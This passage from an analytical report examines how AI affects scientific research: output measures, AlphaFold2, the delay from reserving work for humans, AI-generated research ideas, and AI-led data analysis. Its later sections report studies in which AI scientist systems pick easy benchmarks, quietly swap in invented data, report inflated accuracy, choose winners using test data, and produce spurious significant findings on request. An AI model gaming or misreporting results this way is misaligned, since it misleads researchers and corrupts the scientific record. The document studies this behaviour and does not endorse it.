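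Renault and colleagues then reran the analysis on real preprints. Output seemed to rise by roughly 43% with a detector like the original, by about 45% when they instead flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", and by about 35% with random flags. They argue that this design can't reveal an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. The 36% to 60% figures are therefore not a sound basis for a cost calculation.

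The other main finding of Kusumegi and colleagues, about writing, doesn't depend on when authors adopted AI. More complex prose went with a better chance of peer-reviewed publication in papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Editors used to be able to treat polished writing as a rough sign of quality. They are losing that sign while reviewers are already scarce, and paper counts don't measure the loss.

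### Does AI narrow science?

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of subjects that AI research covers. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers occupied. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, a pattern typical of many researchers working on one popular problem without building on each other's work. Researchers used AI mostly on topics with plentiful data, and a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference to where they used it.

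The 4.63% is a gap between two groups of papers. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI work displaced work on neglected topics, and this would be hard to see because AI work makes up 0.75% of all papers. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for such a change in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 by measuring how much pairs of papers overlapped in their terms. In physics and mathematics, the diversity of topics stayed flat after 2022, while in computer science it had been falling since long before then. Most of the apparent convergence among biomedical papers came from journals standardising their passages on licensing and author contributions, and it disappeared when the team filtered out 105 stock phrases. Because two random papers share very few terms, this measure of diversity is always near its maximum and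 might miss a shift of a few percent.

Some evidence suggests that AI broadens research instead. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared about 698,000 AI papers with 430,000 others. AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of cited sources. Their advantage in introducing new terms that other papers later reused was smaller, at 10 points for papers that adapted AI to their problem and 2 for papers that applied an existing tool. These findings are also associations. Narrowing is a plausible downside of delegation, but it looks small so far, and nobody has shown it across science as a whole.

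### Counting discoveries

AlphaFold2 allows a better test. Its task is well defined, and researchers deposit the protein structures they solve by experiment in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Solving one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that researchers solved protein structures by experiment at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold2 as before. Biologists kept running experiments and used the predictions as templates for them. The gain appeared in research that builds on structures, where basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold2 rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins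 showed no such rise in the first three years, though the estimates are noisy. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a similarly moderate and mixed effect on patents and clinical articles, and suggests that AlphaFold2 covers only a small part of the work that leads to a drug.

Economists and biologists disagree about where AlphaFold2 steered the experiments themselves. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins according to how much of their structure it predicted with confidence. For fully covered proteins, total deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that did appear were mostly close relatives of solved ones. (A 41% rise for these proteins is compatible with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total if laboratories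 moved their effort from one protein to another.)

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same archive. The share of new structures that came from novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after the release and by late 2024 was 4.4 points above the old trend. This comparison assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued. Mohnen and Gans instead compare proteins with each other over the same years, which I expect to be less vulnerable to other changes in the field.

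Sun and colleagues also propose that a tool broadens a field if it raises the chance of success most where knowledge is thinnest, and narrows it if it helps most where data are already plentiful. A funder could use this test to predict a new AI system's effect before deciding how freely to let grantees use it.

The best-known evidence that AI speeds up discovery turned out to be unusable. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service referred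 to it.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, asked people to stop relying on it. The preprint archive has since removed it, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the paper. No journal had published it. The paper probably spread in part because it appeared to measure real discoveries in a real company, which the debate lacked. A figure of 44% in a report on AI and research may come from this paper, so its source is worth checking.

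### Why a researcher can gain more than science does

Google DeepMind (2025) cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis in which researchers using AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more novel structures. Hill and Stein found almost no change in the field's total. Both results can be right if the users were already the more productive laboratories, or if they solved structures that others would have solved anyway. A rule-maker who took the 40% as the gain to science would overestimate how much any restriction on the tool would set science back.

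Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, written partly at the IMT School in Lucca, Italy, attribute the gap between private and social gains to three mechanisms:

- Information asymmetry. A hiring committee that can't tell AI's work from the candidate's learns less from a list of papers about what the candidate will do next. Castellacci and colleagues compare this to Akerlof's classic analysis of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Skilled users of AI may win posts ahead of skilled researchers.
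- Damage to a shared knowledge base. Each researcher sensibly goes where AI works well, and together they neglect other topics. Errors also enter the literature that later researchers and later models learn from. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.
- Depletion of research capacity. AI takes over the tasks through which people learn to do research, so a laboratory can publish more this year while training fewer people who could work without it.

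Castellacci and colleagues argue that each mechanism needs its own remedy, with mandatory disclosure to address the information problem, monitoring of collective effects to protect the knowledge base, and guidance on students' use of AI to protect capacity. A rule that reserves a task for humans should therefore get credit only for preventing losses that a less burdensome rule wouldn't prevent. For example, if a journal worries that it can't tell who did an analysis, requiring authors to disclose their use of AI and defend the analysis takes less time than making them do it by hand.

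### How to calculate the delay

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks without AI, and a rule reserves 20 weeks of that work for humans. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the other 80 weeks shrink to 8. The project then takes 28 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. In general, if r is the share of the work reserved and s is the speed-up on the rest, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

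Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If r is 0.2 and s is 100, the overall speed-up is about 4.8. It cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here, however fast AI becomes.

| Speed-up on delegated work | Time with 20% reserved | Time with nothing reserved | Delay from the reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 weeks | 50 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 28 weeks | 10 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 100 times | 20.8 weeks | 1 week | 19.8 weeks |

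With the reserved work done by hand, the project takes 2.8 times as long as under full delegation when s is 10 and 20.8 times as long when s is 100, and the ratio keeps growing as AI gets faster. But no single project, such as developing a drug that patients are waiting for, is delayed by more than the 20 weeks that work takes. When s is 100, a laboratory that could have finished 100 projects in 100 weeks under full delegation would finish about five.

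Reducing the reserved share also increases the overall speed-up more as AI improves. Cutting the share from 20% to 5% raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 6.9 when s is 10, and from 4.8 to 16.8 when s is 100. The effect of a rule written for today's systems therefore needs to be recalculated every time AI gets much faster.

The formula is deliberately crude. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a fuller model in which progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. The formula assumes that every step must finish before the next begins and that only the reserved work resists acceleration. In practice several other things change the price:

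- Some work goes no faster whoever does it. If tomato seedlings need 50 of the 100 weeks to grow, then with s at 100 the project takes 70.3 weeks with the reservation and 50.5 without it. The reservation makes it 1.4 times as long instead of 20.8.
- Steps can overlap. People can interpret one experiment while AI runs the next, and the reservation then delays little until results arrive faster than people can read them.
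- Speed is worth less if the answer is wrong. A human check that catches a serious error may save more time than it takes. Equally, if people do the reserved task worse than AI would, the rule costs more than the formula suggests.
- AI creates work. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis by Grafström in which verification and compliance offset the time saved, and researchers probably end up working more.

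The formula also assigns no value to what people learn or understand by doing the work, so it measures the loss from reserving a task for people but not the benefit.

### Slower science can cost lives

If a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and reserving some tasks for people delays it by 20 weeks, about 3,800 people die who would otherwise have lived. If AI does research better than people, as Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout, the delay doesn't even make the result more accurate. They acknowledge the force of the objection that the value of understanding might justify individuals doing science for its own sake, but not funders paying for slower science.

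Their main reply is that their tests wouldn't keep a working treatment from patients. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. A drug that AI discovers could likewise go into use once it succeeds in clinical trials, while researchers work out why it succeeds. This deals with the delay between finding a treatment and using it, but finding one would still take longer if people must choose among the candidates and interpret each experiment themselves.

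Heidari and Mohseni also extend their point about correcting failures to the extreme case, arguing that humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. This is a good reason to keep that ability somewhere, but it doesn't require using the ability in every project. A field that did one project in ten without AI might keep its skills and lose much less time than if it did every project that way.

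The AlphaFold2 results suggest that reserving work for people may cause fewer deaths today than the example implies. If newly predicted structures haven't yet led to more early drug research, other steps are holding treatments back, and people could do some of the reserved work while those steps proceed. That may change in the long run if AI speeds up those steps too.

Heidari and Mohseni's emergency exception, which they call an urgent-need track, covers cases where even the research can't wait. A severe epidemic would clearly meet its requirement of exceptional stakes, and people would still decide which risks of a vaccine are acceptable.

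It is hard to decide what else counts as exceptional. A common cancer may kill as many people every year as an epidemic does once. If it qualifies, much of medical research could move to the urgent-need track, and the understanding test would no longer apply where delegation is most tempting. If it doesn't, patients with familiar diseases wait longer for the sake of an understanding that benefits everyone. Heidari and Mohseni don't set a threshold. A medical funder could start by asking anyone who wants to reserve a task to estimate how many weeks that would add, and to explain to patients' representatives why the delay is worth it.

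## Choosing research questions and hypotheses

Choosing a research question involves generating candidates, ranking them, and committing money and people's time to one of them. The tomato group might list forty possible studies of soil bacteria, rank them by promise, and then give one of them a student and half a greenhouse for a year. A rule that "humans choose the question" doesn't specify which of these steps it covers, and the case for delegating to AI differs between them. AI can generate the candidates if someone makes sure they vary. It can also rank experiments that serve a fixed goal, and in one field it does so better than experts, but it is much less reliable at ranking the goals. A person should mostly keep the decision to commit resources, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of AI's ideas.

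### How good are AI's ideas?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (computing that deals with text) to write up one idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The Stanford team put every idea into a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them blind from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, were too close to show a clear difference. However, the researchers didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

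In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

| Average score (1–10) | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, as a proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
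| Overall, after execution | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, as a proposal | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.78 | 4.13 |

The scores of AI's ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures the team compared. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so we can't conclude that they were better. But the experts who read the proposals clearly overrated the AI ones. Having people pick from a list of AI proposals relies on the same kind of judgment.

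Both experiments used a 2024 model. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in November 2026. They gave six newer models the literature from four areas of computing through 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely these matched papers published in 2026. Human papers overlap only slightly with one another, and the proposals overlapped with them about 18% as much. The proposals matched the papers more closely on which problem to study than on how to study it.

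In a study by Zhong and colleagues, AI proposals that matched no paper mostly looked like weaker ideas rather than good ones that everyone had missed. Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI's proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. For proposals that matched no paper, the gap in expected success was 26 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because published papers have already survived their own experiments, reviewers correctly suspected AI in 86% of their reviews of its proposals, and the six models were mostly small, cheap ones. Even so, one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution.

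Stronger models produce plenty of usable candidates. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. Of the 415 they proposed, three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. (Every judge in this study was an AI model, so the counts are rough.)

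A weak idea takes a minute or two to read, so mediocre average quality is no reason to keep AI from generating ideas. A lack of variety might be a reason.

### Many ideas, but few different ones

Homogenisation is the narrowing of ideas or topics when many people rely on the same or similar AI systems. In an early demonstration outside science, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them the option of getting story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative, especially those by the less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to one another.

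Research ideas show a similar pattern. Of the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues' agent wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. Consulting several systems doesn't help much either, according to a May 2026 position paper by Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 leading models from four companies, and asked each model for ten hypotheses that would extend each paper. They then measured how similar in meaning the answers were, on a scale where identical answers score 1. For the materials papers, answers from the same model averaged 0.72, and answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64.

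Each batch of ten hypotheses amounted to an estimated 2.9 distinct ones when all ten came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten models. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. A second AI system therefore gives a laboratory less of a second opinion than it may expect. The comparison included only models, so it does not show whether ten scientists who had read the same paper would have proposed more varied hypotheses.

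*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the central ideas of 11,683 published papers with ideas that nine models proposed after being given the titles and abstracts of closely related earlier work. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Part of this difference may come from the task, because telling the models to find gaps across a handful of papers is close to asking them to connect those papers. The human researchers had chosen their own reading.

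Zhong and colleagues found a partial remedy for the low diversity of AI research proposals. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 15% for diversity of ideas when told only that they were researchers in code generation, compared with 87% for human papers. Assigning each agent a topic and letting it see other agents' proposals raised the score to 52%. In a different research area, another model given the same treatment scored within a point of the human papers. Telling the Gemini agents which directions were already crowded made almost no difference.

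A laboratory can get more varied ideas from AI by giving it different starting points. But this won't keep a whole field from narrowing if every laboratory starts from the same popular papers. The small narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues measured mostly reflects older kinds of AI, not chatbots that suggest what to study next.

### Can AI rank the candidates?

AI is better at choosing the next experiment on a set problem than at choosing between problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the first skill on eight tasks in AI development. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted their results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The study recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached equivalent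 scores at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost and with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the computing-time ratio has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

Every task came with a score to improve, and nobody had to ask whether the problem was worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a judgment with no such score by showing models pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the team estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

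The 77% overstates how well the humans did, because the team kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident after a discussion and gave clearly different scores. Before the discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement doesn't measure whether the researchers were right, but a rule that reserves ranking for humans because they are good at it would need better evidence.

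AI also seems weak at ranking its own ideas. Kanke had each agent rank five experiments, then had all five run. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first.

This weakness may be temporary, because developers can train models on what happened to earlier ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results for this purpose. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations instead, and reports that its model's judgments carry over to later years and unfamiliar fields. Such a model learns to predict which work other scientists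 will cite, but more training data won't settle whether that work is the most worth doing.

### What makes a question worth asking

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), argues that questions are significant only in relation to human interests. There are endless truths about the world, and most aren't worth anyone's time. Kitcher compares scientific theories to maps. A railway map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, and which is better depends on what its users want to do. Curiosity counts as an interest, but it is human curiosity, shaped by earlier questions.

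If Kitcher is right, AI can't find the most significant question the way it finds the shape of a protein, because it has to work from somebody's interests. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for a solid material to carry the charge in a battery. An AI system can generate candidates that conduct ions well or are easy to manufacture, but someone has to decide which property matters more. They worry that researchers who use AI will gradually favour whatever is easiest to measure, and so put conductivity ahead of recyclability without ever deciding that it matters more.

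A government would have to weigh finding out what most of the universe's matter consists of against developing a malaria vaccine, even if questions like the first would interest any intelligent being.

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) includes a debate on whether people should keep this choice. Botvinick, of Google DeepMind, and Gershman, of Harvard, argue that people should, however capable AI becomes. They argue that judgments of what is interesting, significant or timely depend on a culture's values, which change over time. For example, scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder, and they accept limits on animal experiments that earlier generations did not. In their view, even an AI system that matched people's present values perfectly should not be in charge of how those values develop.

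Schulz and colleagues reply that no such restriction is necessary. They regard AI as more like a research assistant than a piece of software. If an AI system has a record of picking fruitful topics and follows legal and ethical guidelines, they see no reason to refuse its choices. Because nobody can tell in advance which directions will succeed, they think scientists should take any help they can get.

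Botvinick and Gershman answer that a real collaborator is accountable, and that current AI, unlike people, can't be. They add that accepting AI as a colleague would mean accepting that it might prefer to study something else or not feel like explaining what it had found.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "fruitful". An AI system's record can be judged only against some standard of success, and Schulz and colleagues don't say who sets it. Their argument is convincing once the standard is settled, since a laboratory that wants a cheaper battery has little reason to reject a good suggestion because it came from an AI. Botvinick and Gershman are more convincing about the choice of standard, which the direction test also reserves for accountable humans. But their examples, like the election analogy, are about whole societies, so they help less with a single laboratory's choices.

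### Scientists follow fashion too

Scientists need publications, jobs and grants, and a safe extension of a popular topic is more likely to provide them than a risky ten-year project. People who defend human choice sometimes overlook this and compare AI with an ideal scientist. Bisht and colleagues, who are sceptical of autonomous AI scientists, concede that these incentives favour incremental projects and that scientists are prone to confirmation bias. AI has no career to protect, can read outside one specialty, and can work through a list of unfashionable questions for a few dollars each.

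They reply that science corrects individual bias through replication, criticism and the risk to a scientist's reputation. Consulting more AI systems provides less correction if the systems tend to agree. They also doubt that AI would pursue a result that contradicts the literature it learned from. In 1982 Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers believed to be impossible, and they say a statistical model would probably have discarded it. But crystallographers were also hostile to the finding for several years, though Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals eventually won a Nobel Prize, so the example shows the value of one stubborn person more than the openness of human science.

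AI could widen the search for research questions, but so far it doesn't do so by default. In Kanke's test, only about 5% of the experiments opened a direction that the original paper had merely hinted at. Training data seems to matter a great deal. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 project in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed reactions chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Journals rarely publish such failures, so a system that learns only from journals picks up their bias toward successful results, and one that learns from citations probably also somewhat favors fashionable topics.

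Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems publicly register each hypothesis before testing it in a simulation or automated experiment. Researchers in a field could then see which questions were attracting too much attention and which had none.

These arguments support using AI to propose questions and challenge people's rankings. They don't show that AI should make the final choice, because a scientist who follows fashion can at least be asked to justify the choice to colleagues, funders and the people who hoped for a different one.

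### When the human choice is only nominal

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for economics research that leaves the choice of question to a person. The system first checks which variables a dataset contains and how complete they are, then generates candidate questions and screens them for feasibility. A researcher picks one or asks for another round. The agents then analyse the data, write the paper and revise it, and the researcher decides whether it is good enough to publish.

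Over 14 runs on three datasets, HLER generated 79 candidate questions, about six per run. Two researchers judged 87% of them feasible, compared with 41% of those the same model generated without seeing the data. Each run cost about a dollar. Zhu and Wang didn't test whether the human's pick was better than a random one, so their results don't show that the human choice adds anything.

HLER also limits the researcher's choice by proposing only questions the dataset can answer. This avoids many useless suggestions but excludes any question that would need new data. If the most important thing to learn about nutrition in China is something the survey didn't cover, it won't appear on the list.

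Ranking makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI system generates 200 studies for the tomato group, ranks them by expected citations, and shows the group leader the top five. The leader reads all five carefully and approves one, so AI has rejected 195 studies and the leader has rejected four. The leader never sees the study ranked 31st, which is cheap and which local growers badly want, but which few scientists would cite. AI has probably also written the case for each option, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes the leader more likely to choose the top one. The leader has real authority to reject studies, as Heidari and Mohseni require, but little opportunity to approve one that the system hasn't put forward.

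A postdoc's shortlist has the same effect on a smaller scale, because each laboratory has its own postdocs. Hundreds of laboratories may use the same AI system, which would apply the same criteria to choose each laboratory's top five.

The leader can regain most of the choice with little effort. Before looking at the AI's list, the leader can write down what the study should achieve and add a few ideas of their own. The AI can then present its suggestions in random order, along with some it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. If the AI's rankings are no better than the order in which it wrote down its ideas, as Kanke's results suggest, hiding the rankings loses almost nothing. As rankings improve, hiding them will remove more useful information, so the leader might look at them, but only after making a provisional choice.

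### Committing resources

Even AI companies seem to have kept this step for people, at least until recently. Kanke cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of agent use inside four leading AI companies in February and March 2026. METR found no sign that agents were choosing the research agenda or deciding budgets at any of them.

Having a person decide on every project would be wasteful, though. In Kanke's study, proposing, running and rerunning five small experiments cost between $15 and $24 on average, less than many researchers are paid for an hour. A laboratory can reasonably give AI a fixed budget for such pilots on a question that a person has chosen. The case for a human decision is stronger when the project will use up a year of a student's time, laboratory animals or patients' goodwill. None of these can be given back if the question turns out to be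 pointless, and the people affected are entitled to an explanation from someone who could have chosen differently.

Reserving those larger commitments for people adds little delay when projects take months, because the decision may take an afternoon. If AI shortens the projects to a day, waiting an afternoon becomes a serious delay. The laboratory could then have people approve a programme of related studies and its total budget, and let AI choose the individual experiments within it.

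## Analysing data and interpreting results

Once a study is under way, someone has to extract the relevant data, write the code and run the statistics, choose among several defensible analyses, and say what the result means. The case for delegating these steps to AI weakens in roughly that order because people have less to check its work against at the later steps, though AI isn't necessarily worse at them.

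### Screening and extraction

Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the literature on the heat that buildings, vehicles, industry and human bodies release into a city's air. Their August review, *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, documents its use of AI in unusual detail. They concluded that researchers should delegate a task to AI only if AI is capable of it and the researchers understand the task well enough to judge both the output and how AI produced it.

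Screening met both conditions. A database search returned 3,035 records. AI read each title and abstract, decided whether to include the paper, and rated its own confidence. The team provisionally accepted the 276 papers that AI included with high confidence, and two people reviewed each of 262 less certain decisions. Anyone on the team could read an abstract and tell whether AI had applied the rule correctly.

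The team then looked for papers that AI had wrongly rejected. A second AI pass over 2,497 rejections, followed by human reading, recovered 25. People also checked a random sample of 90 of the remaining high-confidence rejections and found none relevant, which puts the miss rate in that group below about 4%, with 95% confidence. In a sample of 60 medium-confidence rejections, nine looked doubtful. None of the nine was relevant, but the team still checked the rest of that group and found 12 more relevant papers. The first pass had therefore missed at least 37 relevant papers, compared with a final collection of 577.

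If 2,000 of the rejections were high-confidence ones, a 4% bound on the miss rate would allow for up to 80 lost papers. The true number is probably much lower, but lowering the bound to 1% would take a sample of about 380 with no wrongly rejected papers. The looser bound hardly matters for this review, which doesn't aim for a complete bibliography, but a review of a drug's rare side effects would need a tighter one.

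Judging which papers contained evidence of feedback initially failed the second condition. (One example of feedback is that a warmer city runs more air conditioning, which releases more heat.) AI found many papers that discussed such effects, but the researchers had no clear criterion for which ones counted. They found one only after working out the theory behind the review. A paper had to report a number for the strength of the feedback, or enough information to derive one, and thirteen papers did. AI could then apply the rule and people could check the results, so the obstacle had been the researchers' lack of a clear criterion.

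The researchers worked out several of their criteria by correcting AI's attempts. For example, some papers measured how much urbanisation in general warms a city, and AI recorded their results as estimates of the warming from waste heat. A reviewer noticed, the team added the distinction to the prompt, and AI applied it to every paper from then on. Reviewers modified or rejected AI's extraction in 627 of 959 decisions. The criteria kept changing, so this isn't an error rate, but it does show that reviewers weren't simply approving AI's work. A human made the most consequential unnoticed error, miscalculating a summary statistic that went uncorrected for months.

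### Code and statistics

Analysis code is easy to check when people already know the right answer. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the analyses in 48 social science papers that people had reproduced. The best three agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to papers that describe their methods incompletely. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce a well-known paper on immigration and support for the welfare state. Both matched its numbers when they had the original code. When they had only the description of the methods, they got the sign and significance right for 69% and 78% of the estimates, but almost never the exact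 numbers. The original paper had left out four choices about how to build the sample, such as how to code people who gave no answer about their income.

In an experiment with 288 researchers, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025) found that teams who left most of the work to AI did substantially worse than teams working without AI or with its help. The experiment used models that are now old. In *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research*, Davidson writes that agents are now arguably better at coding, debugging and checking data than the vast majority of social scientists. But Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March, found that only 20% had adopted coding agents, while 81% had tried chatbots in their research.

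Code can run correctly and still produce a misleading paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 (a version of Sakana AI's system). They invented a task that neither system could have met in training, which was to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They then looked for four faults:

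- **Choosing easy tests.** The AI Scientist v2 could choose from 20 datasets in five grades of difficulty. It took 18% of its choices from the easiest grade when it couldn't see the best existing scores, and 47% when it could. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.
- **Training on the test data.** Neither system did this. But both sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one, and their papers didn't always disclose it. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more, although the researchers had put in enough wrong labels to limit an honest score to about 70% or 80%.
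- **Reporting the flattering measure.** Neither system seemed to do this deliberately. However, which of two equally valid measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one the instructions mentioned first.
- **Picking winners afterwards.** The researchers took sets of five finished experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the one that had done worst in training and validation now did best on the final test. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from none before the swap. For Agent Laboratory the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

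The last fault is serious because test data should be used only once, as a final check. A system that uses them to pick its best experiment will report a better score than it would get on new data.

Luo and colleagues then gave research projects to an AI auditor. Half of the projects had a given fault, sometimes planted by the researchers. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as good as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it also flagged 30% of the sound projects. Newer systems may not have these particular faults, but a finished paper still won't list the experiments that its author left out. A student who signs off on an AI-written analysis therefore needs the logs and enough time to read them.

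### Choosing among defensible analyses

Competent analysts can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. The teams had made different reasonable choices about which variables to include and which model to fit.

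AI agents disagree in much the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The middle half of the agents' estimates of growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of this spread came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even a choice as small as how to break ties in a sort changed which records counted as first occurrences.

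Having the agents review each other's work barely reduced the disagreement. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. A laboratory that lets its agents see each other's reports until they agree may therefore treat their agreement as confirmation of a result when they have only copied each other.

Early results suggested that a user's opinions could steer an agent's analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, then asked all of them whether immigration reduces support for welfare. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Across this and three other topics, 86% of the analyses passed an AI review. Human experts reviewed a sample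 of 40, and 78% of these were passed by a majority of their reviewers.

This effect may already be fading. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents* and found much the same gap with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Alizadeh and colleagues also saw no shift in estimates when they gave their agents an anti-immigration belief.

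However, agents still produce impressive results when asked for them. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and counted how often the answer was statistically significant (p below 0.05). With a test chosen in advance, this should happen 5% of the time.

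| Agent | Reported a significant effect where none existed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

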